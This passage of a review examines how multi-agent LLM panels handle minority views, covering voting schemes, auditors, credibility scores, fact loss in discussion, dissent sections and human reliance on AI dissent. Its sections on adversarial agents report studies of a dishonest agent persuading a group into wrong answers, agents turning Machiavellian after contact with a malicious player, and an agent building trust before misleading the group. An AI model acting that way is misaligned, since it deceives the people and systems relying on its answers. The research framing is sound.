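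He and colleagues divided the splits into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four. They then chose the thresholds by comparing those scores with the right answers, and measured the gain on the same scores. The 1.71-point gain is therefore the largest that any permitted set of thresholds could have produced on these questions. The gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

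The choice of thresholds also explains some of the system's consistency. The search could usually pick a threshold so high that no answers flipped, which made a loss on any test very unlikely. On CommonsenseQA, where the minority was right in 47% of splits, the search would find a threshold that produced a gain roughly two times in three, even with a classifier that ranked the splits at random. He et al. also report gains with all 20 random seeds, but every run used the same discussions.

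The best single threshold for all six tests gained 1.08 points, or 19 questions. This figure is also slightly optimistic, but it's a better guide because choosing one threshold leaves much less room to fit chance patterns in the data than choosing six. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting and recommend choosing thresholds by cross-validation in future.

Some of the signal is surely real. When the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct minority and a randomly chosen wrong one from GSM8K, it scores the correct one higher 96% of the time, a figure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Arithmetic disputes may be easy to judge because one side can point to the other's mistake. On WinoGrande the figure is 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

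The estimated probabilities are too high. If they were accurate, overturning the majority whenever the estimate exceeded 0.5 should have produced a gain, but a single threshold did so only at 0.61 or higher. Anyone using the system on a new kind of question would therefore need past disputes with known answers to find a safe threshold.

The reliance on GPT-4o is a smaller problem. He and colleagues chose LightGBM to avoid the errors that language models share, yet eight of its features come from a language model. Without these features, the gain falls only to 1.43 points, again with retuned thresholds. More seriously, the baselines omit both the best of the three models alone and a vote on the models' first answers, which is often as good as a vote after discussion.

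### Auditing the point of disagreement

In the migration example, all three agents might write that the team will restore the backup if the move fails. Two then conclude that the records are safe, while the third notes that nobody has ever tested a restore. The agents disagree only about whether the plan makes the records safe, and a judge who reads three full assessments could easily miss that.

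*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that finds such steps automatically. It cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that forks wherever the agents diverge. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It checks facts, logic, constraints and assumptions, picks a branch, and continues until it reaches an answer.

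The auditor also sees how many agents support each branch, which could lead it to follow the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore train it on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the number of supporters doesn't indicate which is right.

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor kept the right answer in 97.3% of cases where the majority had it, and recovered it in 65.4% of cases where only a minority did. At those rates, it does better than always following the majority if the minority is right in more than about 4% of the cases where either side is right. An ordinary LLM judge kept 89.6% and recovered 6.7%, so the minority would have to be right in more than about 61% of those cases. The results on AMC, a set of competition problems, look less decisive. AgentAuditor scored 91.7% and 81.8% on the same two measures, against the judge's 83.3% and 72.7%, but those percentages are consistent with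 only 12 and 11 problems, so each lead would be a single problem.

Across four discussion systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by 3.2 points on average. The auditor had trained on practice questions from the same benchmarks, which may explain some of its lead over the judge. Its gain over voting was smaller with better agents. On GSM8K, the gain was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model, but 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored above 92% by voting.

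The method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, because the tree then has no branch at that step. Yang and colleagues also warn that a structured audit may look more reliable than a vote and lead people to trust a wrong answer.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

A system can also overturn a majority without reading any reasons, if it knows that the minority is usually more accurate. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weights for agents whose errors are independent. For a question with K options, an agent with accuracy x gets a vote of weight

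ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

With two options, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a log-odds weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One agent of the first kind should therefore overrule two of the second, whose combined weight is 1.69. If all the agents are equally accurate, the majority always wins, and overturning it can be justified only by examining the agents' reasons.

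This rule, Optimal Weight, requires knowing each agent's accuracy. Ai and colleagues estimate it without an answer key, from how often the agents agree. For two options and independent errors, the agreement rate a of agents i and j satisfies

2a − 1 = (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1).

Three agents give three such equations, which are enough to solve for all three accuracies. For example, agreement rates of 66%, 66% and 58% imply accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%.

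Correlated errors can badly distort this calculation. Suppose the two weaker agents are copies that always give the same answer. They then agree 100% of the time, and the equations imply that both copies are always right and that the best agent is right only 66% of the time. The method treats their shared mistakes as evidence of skill and gives the copies more weight, when it should count them as one voter.

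In practice the models weren't that similar, and the weights helped a little. With four models from different families, these were the results:

| Task | Majority vote | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

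The weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8% on general-knowledge questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Adding a weaker model from each family lowered accuracy on all three tasks, though it remained higher than with a majority vote. Extra voters could not lower accuracy if the weights were accurate and the models' errors were independent, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

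Ai and colleagues also propose Inverse Surprising Popularity, which compares the votes for an answer with the number expected if the other agents had answered differently. With two options, this amounts to a weighted vote. Each agent's weight is 1 plus the average of 2a − 1 across the other agents, where a is how often it agrees with each one. If agents agree more often than chance, every weight lies between 1 and 2, so one agent can't outvote two. The rule therefore could not have stopped the migration. It can break a tie, but it can't reverse a majority in any group of fewer than nine agents, because agreement between two agents on opposite sides adds the same amount to both totals.

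### Scoring the whole discussion

*Free-MAD*, by Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), scores every answer that agents give during a discussion. An answer gets 20 points for each agent that starts with it. In each later round, it gets 20 more for each agent that keeps it. When an agent switches, its old answer loses 25 points and its new one gains 30. The program halves these later gains and losses in the first round of discussion and divides them by three in the second, because later switches are more likely to come from conformity.

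Suppose three agents all start with answer B, and two switch to A in the only round of discussion. A final vote picks A, but Free-MAD picks B by 45 points to 30. But if nobody in the migration panel changes position, approval wins 60 to 30. The scoring can protect an answer that agents abandoned during discussion, but it does little for a view that was in the minority from the start.

Cui and colleagues also tell the agents that others may be adversarial, and to change their answer only if it is clearly wrong. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 54.1% for ordinary discussion followed by a vote, 55.7% with the new instructions, 61.4% with the new scoring, and 64.4% with both. Most of the gain came from the scoring. The scoring may have helped partly by breaking ties, since most of the tests used four agents, and Cui and colleagues note that existing methods settle ties at random or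 take the first answer. On logic and knowledge questions, the scoring worked better without the instructions, perhaps because agents that lacked the relevant knowledge benefited from following the others.

### Minorities that are wrong or dishonest

All of these methods risk giving a minority undue influence. He and colleagues found that in six of Minority Sentinel's nine wrong flips, the mistaken minority behaved much like a correct one, holding its position and offering confident, apparently independent arguments. GPT-4o mini was the minority in six of the nine. Its role instructions were not to change its answer unless it found a real error in its own reasoning, so its persistence was weak evidence that it was right.

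A dishonest agent could fake the same signs. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one persuasive agent arguing for wrong answers can lower a group's accuracy by 10–40%. Adding agents, adding rounds and giving simple defensive instructions didn't reliably help. Giving agents retrieved documents could make matters worse, because it made flawed arguments look more credible.

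Contact with a hostile agent may also change how other agents behave. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three language models played games in which each could cooperate with or exploit the others. In some games, all three had the same neutral instructions. In others, one had neutral instructions, one had benevolent instructions, and one had orders to win by any means. Before and after each game, a neutral player answered yes-or-no questions about its traits. The table shows the percentage-point change in its agreement with Machiavellian statements.

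| Neutral player's model | All players neutral | One malicious player | Instructions repeated | Instructions and trait statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Two of the four models became clearly more Machiavellian after playing with a malicious agent, and the other two barely reacted. Repeating a player's original instructions made things worse, perhaps because they began by calling it a competitive game player. Chang and colleagues got better results by also reminding the model of statements it had agreed with before the game. But they took those reminders from the same collection of statements they used to measure the traits, so some of the improvement may just be the model repeating what it had read. Also, the experiment measured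 questionnaire answers after competitive games, not the behavior of a panel writing a recommendation.

Suppressing minorities isn't safe either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which conformity could push a population of individually aligned agents into a stable misaligned state.

#### Credibility scores

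Past performance offers a way to tell useful dissenters from harmful ones. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent the same initial score, such as 0.5, and update it after each question:

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one, and η is the learning rate. A judge model can estimate how much each agent contributed to the answer. For groups that don't communicate, the system can instead calculate how much the reward changes when it adds an agent's answer to different subsets of the other agents' answers. With η = 0.1, an agent's score falls from 0.5 to 0.475 when it contributes half of a completely wrong answer, and to about 0.18 after 20 such answers. The system then weights answers by the agents' scores or shows the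 scores to the model that writes the final answer.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on groups of five small models, in which three agents tried to mislead the other two. A majority vote would be unreliable in such groups, but the scores let the system follow a reliable minority. On GSM8K, the scores raised accuracy from 65% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5 7B agents that exchanged messages at random. They also helped in nearly every other setting, but lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B agents on open-ended research questions by 7 points when the agents communicated in a chain.

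The method depends on reliable feedback. GPT-4o mini graded the team's answers in these tests, and a grader that makes the same mistakes as the agents will reward wrong answers. An agent could also earn a good score on routine questions and then mislead the group when more is at stake. For a one-time decision such as the migration, the company would learn which agent to trust only after the move. That is a reason to show both views to the person who has to approve it.

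## Preserving dissent in the written recommendation

The person who approves the migration will probably read one page, written after the agents have finished. That page can leave out an objection even if no agent refuted it.

### What a consensus leaves out

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured how many facts are lost while agents discuss a disputed question. Their framework, DelibTrace, starts with a text and a yes-or-no question about it. The texts were 1,044 news articles and 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit, where readers had disagreed about who was in the wrong. GPT-5 breaks each text into *atomic facts*, short statements that a reader can check one at a time. It then merges overlapping facts and marks those that could affect the answer as critical. GPT-5 is told to keep at most 15 facts per text, though the news articles averaged slightly more.

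GPT-5 then sorts the facts into four overlapping, incomplete sets. Each agent gets one set and a position, yes or no, and writes a post that must mention all the facts in its set. For three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrite their own. They are told to keep the facts and details they know as far as possible. After each round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts still appear.

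The panels started with practically all the critical facts. This is the share that at least one agent still mentioned when every agent could read all the others:

| Model | Dilemmas, round 1 | Dilemmas, round 3 | News, round 1 | News, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 46.5% | 65.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 78.3% | 92.4% | 71.5% |

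The worst losses, about 72%, came when GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news and each could read only one to three others.

The agents' positions also converged. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly between yes and no, and zero when it is unanimous. For GPT-4.1, entropy fell steadily from round to round. Telling the agents to be stubborn preserved much more of the disagreement but hardly changed how many facts survived. A panel can therefore end with a split vote but have lost the reasons for it.

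Rewriting alone explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts about the news three times without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion. But the prompt for later rounds contains only the posts, not the original list of facts, so agents can't recover a fact that is missing from every post they see. The agents also had to fit their view into one paragraph. Agents that could reread their documents or write at more length would probably lose less.

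Wan and colleagues also report that the average agent kept only 12–39% of its own critical facts, but that figure exaggerates the loss. They divide the number of facts found in both the agent's original set and its new post by the number found in either. An agent that keeps all four of its facts and adds four from its colleagues therefore scores only 50%. The panel figures in the table don't have this problem.

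The facts that survived were more general than those that were lost. GPT-5 judged that a reader who had only the surviving facts would be seriously misled in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. Wan and colleagues also tested the panel on clear-cut dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly from the full text, and the panel's majority got 19.2% of them wrong. Because they chose only dilemmas the single model got right, the panel could not do better, and some of its errors may be ordinary variation between runs.

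Mixing different models in a panel may add very little by itself. A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news, while a panel of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. But when each model in the mixed panel formed a panel of its own, those panels kept an average of 56.2%, only 3.6 percentage points less than the mixed panel.

### What remains after an agent gives in

Mansuri and colleagues studied withholding by asking agents for private answers, while Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the models. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" To answer Madrid, a model has to work out Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

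At that moment, Ni and Zou read the model's internal activity with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates the activity at one layer into the words the model is poised to produce. They counted how often the unstated premise (Spain) ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. A score of 0.85 means the premise appeared there 85 percentage points more often than the unrelated entity.

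| Model | Gave in | Premise score after giving in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise score, first answer hidden | Premise score under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned. Llama agents barely did so until Ni and Zou hid their earlier answer from them. Most of these traces are faint. If the premise must rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score falls to 0.12 for the smaller Qwen model and to zero for the others.

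The last column comes from a control in which a coordinator ordered every agent to state the wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and nearly all complied. The order gave them no evidence that the answer was true, so they had no reason to change their minds, yet the premise almost vanished in three of the models. Ni and Zou conclude that a low score doesn't show an agent has been persuaded. An agent that knows what it has to say may not work out its own answer.

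A high score doesn't prove that the agent still believes its first answer, either. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, so a model can infer Spain from the question again even while it answers Rome. Agents that had never given a first answer also represented the premise when they joined the majority. As a group, the agents that gave in also represented the premise behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.16 to 0.40 in the same three models, and by the same reasoning that would count as belief in the opposite view.

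Some evidence suggests that the premise still affects the Qwen models' answers. When Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the premise, the original answer returned in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 19% for the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity. Strengthening the premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

None of this offers a practical way to count hidden dissenters. In all four models, when three copies discussed questions freely, a first-round vote based on the internal readings was slightly less accurate than a vote on the stated answers. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent models don't have. Asking each agent what it thinks before the discussion begins is far simpler.

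### Keeping an objection until the final draft

#### Private answers first

Each agent should write down its answer and reasons before it sees any other agent's, and the system should store them outside the discussion. Sela kept evaluators apart for the same purpose. These records also show who later changed position, so someone can check whether a new fact explains the change.

Ni and Zou's results suggest also showing agents their own first answers during the discussion. When that answer was hidden, the smaller Qwen model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. Three of the four models gave in more often without it, but Llama gave in less often, so a designer would have to test this on the model in use. Seeing its first answer may also make an agent stick to a mistake.

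#### A ledger of evidence and caveats

The second step is a list of claims that stays in every agent's prompt, whether or not anyone repeats them. For the migration, it might begin like this:

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The new system works | Test report | Passed |
| The backup job runs every night | Backup log | Confirmed |
| The team can restore the backup | None | Nobody has tried |

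An approving agent could easily treat the second row as support for the third. The ledger makes that harder by showing that the third row has no source.

Wan and colleagues suggest shared ledgers and explicit tracking of caveats as future work but haven't tested either. One of their experiments gives a reason to expect some benefit. They gave one agent a fabricated version of a news story, and the fabrication ended up in 58.9% of the panels' final outputs. The agents together had the facts needed to recognise it, but no single agent had them all. GPT-4.1 recognised every fabrication when it had the whole article to compare it with.

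The scoring method in DelibTrace could also serve as a final check. A model would compare the ledger with the draft recommendation and list the entries that the draft omits. Most omissions will be harmless, since a useful recommendation can't repeat everything, but deciding which ones matter is harder than listing them. When people checked GPT-5's labels for which facts were critical, they matched the labels about 77% of the time and agreed only moderately with one another. It therefore seems sensible for the agent that raised a claim, rather than the agent that writes the draft, to judge whether the draft still states it fairly.

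#### A section for dissent

The draft then needs a section for objections the panel hasn't resolved. It should record who objects, to which part of the recommendation, on what evidence, and how the majority replied, if it did. "Some concerns remain about backups" would technically preserve the third agent's dissent, but it is too vague for a reader to act on.

#### A condition that would settle the dispute

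Finally, both sides should agree on an observation that would change the recommendation, and the document should name who will make it and by when. This helps only when the dispute is about a fact. If the agents agree that a restore would take nine hours but disagree on whether the company can tolerate being offline that long, no test will settle the dispute. The document can then list which choice follows from which priority, and the person who signs it has to choose.

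Here is how the migration panel's advice might read as a consensus:

> The panel recommends moving the customer records this weekend. The new system has passed its tests and the schedule is sound. The team should take the usual backup precautions and monitor the move closely.

And here it is with the dissent:

> The company should move the customer records this weekend if the latest backup passes a restore test by 5 p.m. on Friday. Two of the three agents approve the plan as it stands because the new system has passed its tests and the schedule is sound. The third agent opposes it because nobody has ever restored the backup, so the company may not be able to recover the records if the move damages them. The other two agents relied on the backup but gave no evidence that it works. To test it, the operations team should restore it to a spare server and compare it with the live records. If the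 records match, the third agent has no remaining objection. If they don't match, or if nobody has run the test by the deadline, the company should postpone the move.

Every factual statement in the first version is true, but it omits the one fact that would make a careful manager hesitate. The second version reports the same two-to-one vote and also shows that neither approval rested on any evidence about the backup. It requires the company to run one test, which it should probably have run anyway.

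### Meta Council

*Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, a system that produces a document with a section for dissent. Liu is the paper's only author and gives an email address at the system's own domain, meta-council.com, so the paper's tests are a developer's tests of his own product.

Meta Council has more than 100 written personas, such as an epidemiologist or a constitutional lawyer, each with its own method of analysis and criteria for decisions. A panel usually consists of five agents that run on the same model and never read one another's work. Each agent gives a recommendation, a confidence score, its main considerations, the risks it sees, and the points on which a reasonable expert might disagree with it. Another call to a model combines these into a document with seven parts:

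- an executive summary
- an analysis arranged by theme
- the points of agreement
- the dissenting views, with each dissenter's name, weight and confidence
- a table of risks
- a recommended action
- an overall confidence score

The weights reflect how relevant each persona's expertise is supposed to be. Most panels also include a safety officer, whose weight is usually 2.0 and whose objections always appear in the document. Liu calls this role a veto gate, but the safety officer can't block a recommendation. The session stops only if the safety officer fails to produce a usable answer. In the migration example, the safety officer's objection to the untested backup would get a prominent paragraph, but the document could still recommend going ahead.

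#### What the 450 runs measured

Liu reports more than 450 runs, which is less than it sounds. One rerun of 20 questions, with three methods and five panels, makes 300 runs by itself. The multiple-choice tests compared a majority vote, the weighted synthesis, and a method that Liu calls "single best", which takes the answer of whichever agent is most confident. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with 20 questions in each set:

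| Questions | Most confident agent | Majority vote | Weighted synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and medicine, first run | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| Business and medicine, average of five reruns | 66% | 74% | 79% |
| Law | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| Software engineering | 80% | 75% | 50% |

The paper's abstract gives the first row as its main result on multiple-choice questions. In the reruns, which used different selections of agents, synthesis overtook the vote and the most confident agent never scored below 60%. Its 50% in the first run therefore looks like an unlucky draw that made both other methods look better by comparison. Across the first run, law and software, the most confident agent got 41 of 60 questions right, the vote 42 and synthesis 35.

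Liu suggests that legal and engineering questions often have one correct answer that rests on a specific authority, so the agents that don't know the authority dilute the answer of the one that does. That could be true, but each set has only 20 questions, and Liu offered the explanation after the results were in. A synthesis is also an odd way to answer a multiple-choice question, since a written document is meant to say more than which option is correct.

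The free-text tests should suit it better. Liu scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer, and the synthesis beat the most confident agent by 29–58% in three subjects. The paper calls this semantic similarity, but the score measures shared words and characters. Weighted word frequencies make up 50% of it, shared keywords 35% and approximate text matching 15%. In medicine, where the relative gain was largest, the score rose from 0.083 to 0.131 out of a maximum of 1. No human expert judged the answers, and a document that merges five answers will tend to contain more of the reference's keywords whether or not its advice is better.

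Liu also gives a 95% confidence interval that can't describe the reported results. The interval for the improvement over the most confident agent is 0.073 to 0.141, but the average improvements in the three subjects are 0.035, 0.048 and 0.030, all below that range.

#### Whether the dissent section helps

None of Liu's comparisons isolates the effect of the dissent section. Every synthesis included one, and the two rival methods had neither a synthesis nor a dissent section, so any difference could come from the extra model call, the weights or the longer text instead. The weights don't seem to be the reason, because equal weights did slightly better than expertise weights in medicine and policy.

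Liu recorded whether the dissenting views were correct, and the rate was close to zero in every experiment. He attributes this to the difficulty of scoring a written objection against a multiple-choice answer, which is plausible. Still, the experiments provide no evidence that the preserved dissents were worth reading.

A fair test would give the same five answers to the same synthesising model twice, once with instructions to write a dissent section and once without. Reviewers who knew which faults had been planted in the original proposal could count how many each document revealed. This would be cheap because the panel accounts for most of the cost. With Claude Opus 4.6, a query cost about $1.51 without the synthesis and $1.59 with it.

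Requiring dissent from every agent makes the dissent section less informative, because a section that is always full doesn't show whether the panel was divided. The prompt asks agents how somebody might disagree with their own recommendation, so an agent can fill in this field while agreeing with everybody else. In the Qwen panels, an average of 4.4 to 5 of the five agents raised dissenting points, while in panels of Claude Haiku 4.5 fewer than one in five did. The document would be more useful if it separated agents that recommend something else from agents that agree but have a reservation.

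The opposite failure occurred with a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. All five personas gave the same answer to 19 of 20 questions, and the panel got eight wrong. Keeping agents apart prevents them from talking one another out of an objection, but the dissent section will still be empty if no agent has one.

The overall confidence score is no substitute for preserved dissent because it would not help a reader tell which recommendations to doubt. Liu presents the score as calibrated, meaning that it should match how often the document is right, but it averaged 0.50 in every set of results, including the questions on which the synthesis was right 75% of the time.

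### Council Mode and Perplexity's Model Council

*Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gets diversity by using different models. According to Liu's summary, the system sends a question to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same time. Another model then writes four sections: consensus, disagreement, findings that only one model reported, and a full analysis.

The section for unique findings is a useful addition because a synthesiser that looked only for contradictions could overlook them. In the migration example, the third agent reports that nobody has tested the backup. This doesn't contradict the other two agents, who never mentioned a restore.

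Liu reports that Council Mode reduced invented or false statements by 35.9% on the HaluEval test, and that these errors rose by 32.7% when a majority vote replaced the synthesis. If both percentages are relative and refer to the same test, the vote alone would have reduced errors by about 15%. This is better evidence for a structured synthesis than Liu's own, because it measures errors instead of shared words. But it compares the whole synthesis with a vote, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the disagreement section either. Mixed panels also did better than panels of one model, an advantage Liu's single-model design can't use.

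At least one widely available product works in a similar way. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched Model Council in February 2026. According to the technology news site CIOL, it sends a user's question to three models, and a synthesiser then reviews their answers, resolves conflicts where it can and writes one answer. The result shows where the models agree and disagree. Thomson Reuters cites the launch in a series on AI advisers for executives, arguing that such systems should be designed to preserve disagreement.

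This kind of display gives the reader a reason to look further, which a single merged answer doesn't. Its value depends on which conflicts the synthesiser treats as resolved. In the migration example, a synthesiser might well decide that "the usual backup precautions" had resolved the only conflict, so the reader also needs access to the original answers.

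## How people use a dissenting AI opinion

The manager who receives the migration panel's advice still has to decide how much weight to give the third agent's objection. If the backup is broken and the manager approves the move because two of the three agents did, that is *overreliance*, which means following advice that is wrong. *Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right, as the manager would by cancelling the move because one agent objected when the backup in fact works. Showing the dissent should make overreliance on the majority's advice less likely, but it can easily make underreliance more likely.

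### The effect of one ally

A single dissenter can make other people less likely to go along with a majority. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which students said which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were actors, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake, but the real participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they went along with the majority only about 5% of the time.

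Conformity fell to about 9% even when the lone dissenter gave a worse answer than the majority's. Much of the effect therefore came from breaking the unanimity. But when the ally joined the majority halfway through, conformity returned to its usual level.

Asch's participants could see the right answer, so anything that made them more independent also made them more accurate. The manager can't see whether the backup works. A dissenting opinion may make an unsure reader more independent without improving the decision.

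### Panels of one, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to agreement and disagreement among AI advisers. Their 348 participants, mostly online workers in Asia, each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person profiled in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. For each case, participants made a prediction, rated their confidence, read the AI advice one adviser at a time, and made a final prediction.

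The comparison of one, three and five advisers included 260 of the participants. The other 88 saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These human-like features made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Over 50 cases, that is about one and a half more right answers on income and two more on dating. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any task. The paper also reports no significant difference between three and five advisers.

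Each adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so a participant who always copied the same adviser would have scored 70%. The typical participant who read three advisers on dating scored slightly lower.

#### What a split vote changed

The next table shows how often participants switched to the panel majority's answer when they had initially disagreed with it. Tsuchiya and Baba don't give standardised effect sizes, so the figures in brackets are each difference divided by the typical spread between participants, calculated from the published standard deviations.

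| Change in the panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3–0 to 2–1 | 84% to 44% (1.5) | 56% to 28% (0.8) | 63% to 35% (1.0) |
| From 5–0 to 4–1 | 88% to 74% (0.5) | 67% to 38% (0.9) | 65% to 42% (0.6) |
| From 4–1 to 3–2 | 74% to 30% (1.4) | 38% to 21% (0.6) | 42% to 28% (0.4) |

All of these drops are statistically significant except the one from 5–0 to 4–1 on income. Participants were much less willing to give up their own answer when even one adviser dissented. Whether that helped them depends on how often the advice they rejected was wrong. In the next table, "accepted" is how often participants who were wrong followed correct advice from the majority, and "resisted" is how often participants who were right kept their answer against wrong advice.

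| Vote | Income: accepted | Income: resisted | Reoffending: accepted | Reoffending: resisted | Dating: accepted | Dating: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 90% | 21% | 54% | 42% | 59% | 32% |
| 2–1 | 46% | 60% | 31% | 75% | 37% | 65% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 20% | 68% | 58% | 63% | 44% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 51% | 35% | 50% | 43% | 62% |
| 3–2 | 31% | 68% | 22% | 84% | 24% | 67% |

With three advisers, a split vote went with less overreliance and more underreliance on every task. Suppose that the dissent caused the whole change, and let a be how often the majority is right when the reader disagrees with it. On income, the dissent gains 39 points when the majority is wrong and loses 44 when it is right, so it improves accuracy only if

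39(1 − a) > 44a,

which means that a must be below about 47%. The same calculation gives 59% for reoffending and 60% for dating. A reader who reacts like these participants would therefore make more mistakes after seeing a dissent from a majority that is usually right. That can still be a good trade when overreliance is the costlier mistake, as it is for the migration.

With three advisers, there is little sign that a dissent helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants accepted right advice at most 11 percentage points more often than wrong advice, whether the panel was unanimous or split. On dating, they followed a unanimous panel more often when it was wrong (68%) than when it was right (59%). Some of these percentages must be based on few cases, because a unanimous panel is seldom wrong.

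Participants' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6, rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points after a 3–0 vote and fell by about 0.2 after a 2–1 vote. Their final answers were more accurate than their first ones after 2–1 and 4–1 votes, but not after 3–2 votes. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement after 3–2 votes to confusion, which some participants mentioned in their comments. A simpler explanation is that a 3–2 majority is weak evidence, so participants had little to gain from it.

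They also argue that unanimous panels pressure participants to conform, but participants with three or five advisers rated that pressure between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. Unanimous panels are also right more often, so it is sensible to follow them more often.

#### Advisers that hadn't deliberated

Each adviser was a decision tree, a small program that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation based on the three features that most influenced the tree's prediction. A dissenting tree could point to different features, such as age instead of working hours, but it couldn't find a mistake in the other advisers' reasoning, and participants had nothing to check. An objection that readers can check, such as "nobody has restored the backup", may better help them separate good advice from bad, although this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

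Tsuchiya and Baba also didn't assign the level of agreement at random. It depended on the case, and the advisers may have split more often on harder ones. On income, participants' average confidence before they saw any advice was 3.90 for cases where the three advisers agreed and 3.47 for cases where they split. Differences in accuracy between unanimous and split panels may therefore reflect the difficulty of the cases and not the dissent. The result on switching is probably more reliable, because less confident people usually take advice more readily, and participants took it less readily when the panel split. A better test would show everybody the same case and the same majority, but hide the dissenter from half of them.

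### AI dissent in a group of people

An AI system can also voice dissent during a discussion. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025) proposed a chat system for people who are afraid to disagree with their superiors. The dissenter messages the system privately, and the system rewrites the objection and posts it as its own.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI dissenter on 96 people in groups of four. Three people in each group played seniors, whose instructions favoured a safe choice, and one played a junior, whose instructions favoured a bold one. The juniors believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group held two discussions, one without AI and one with it, to choose a team leader and a contractor. In the AI discussion, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments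 every eight messages, mostly as questions. In half of the groups, it also relayed messages that the junior had sent it privately, and only the junior knew this.

| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

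The relay made things worse for the juniors it was supposed to protect. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said, and the juniors had to watch the group ignore their arguments. In effect, the system presented a sincere dissenter as a devil's advocate, and devil's advocates were less persuasive than sincere dissenters in Nemeth's experiments. Juniors with the relay also reported more mental effort and time pressure, because they had to manage two conversations and wait for the system's next turn.

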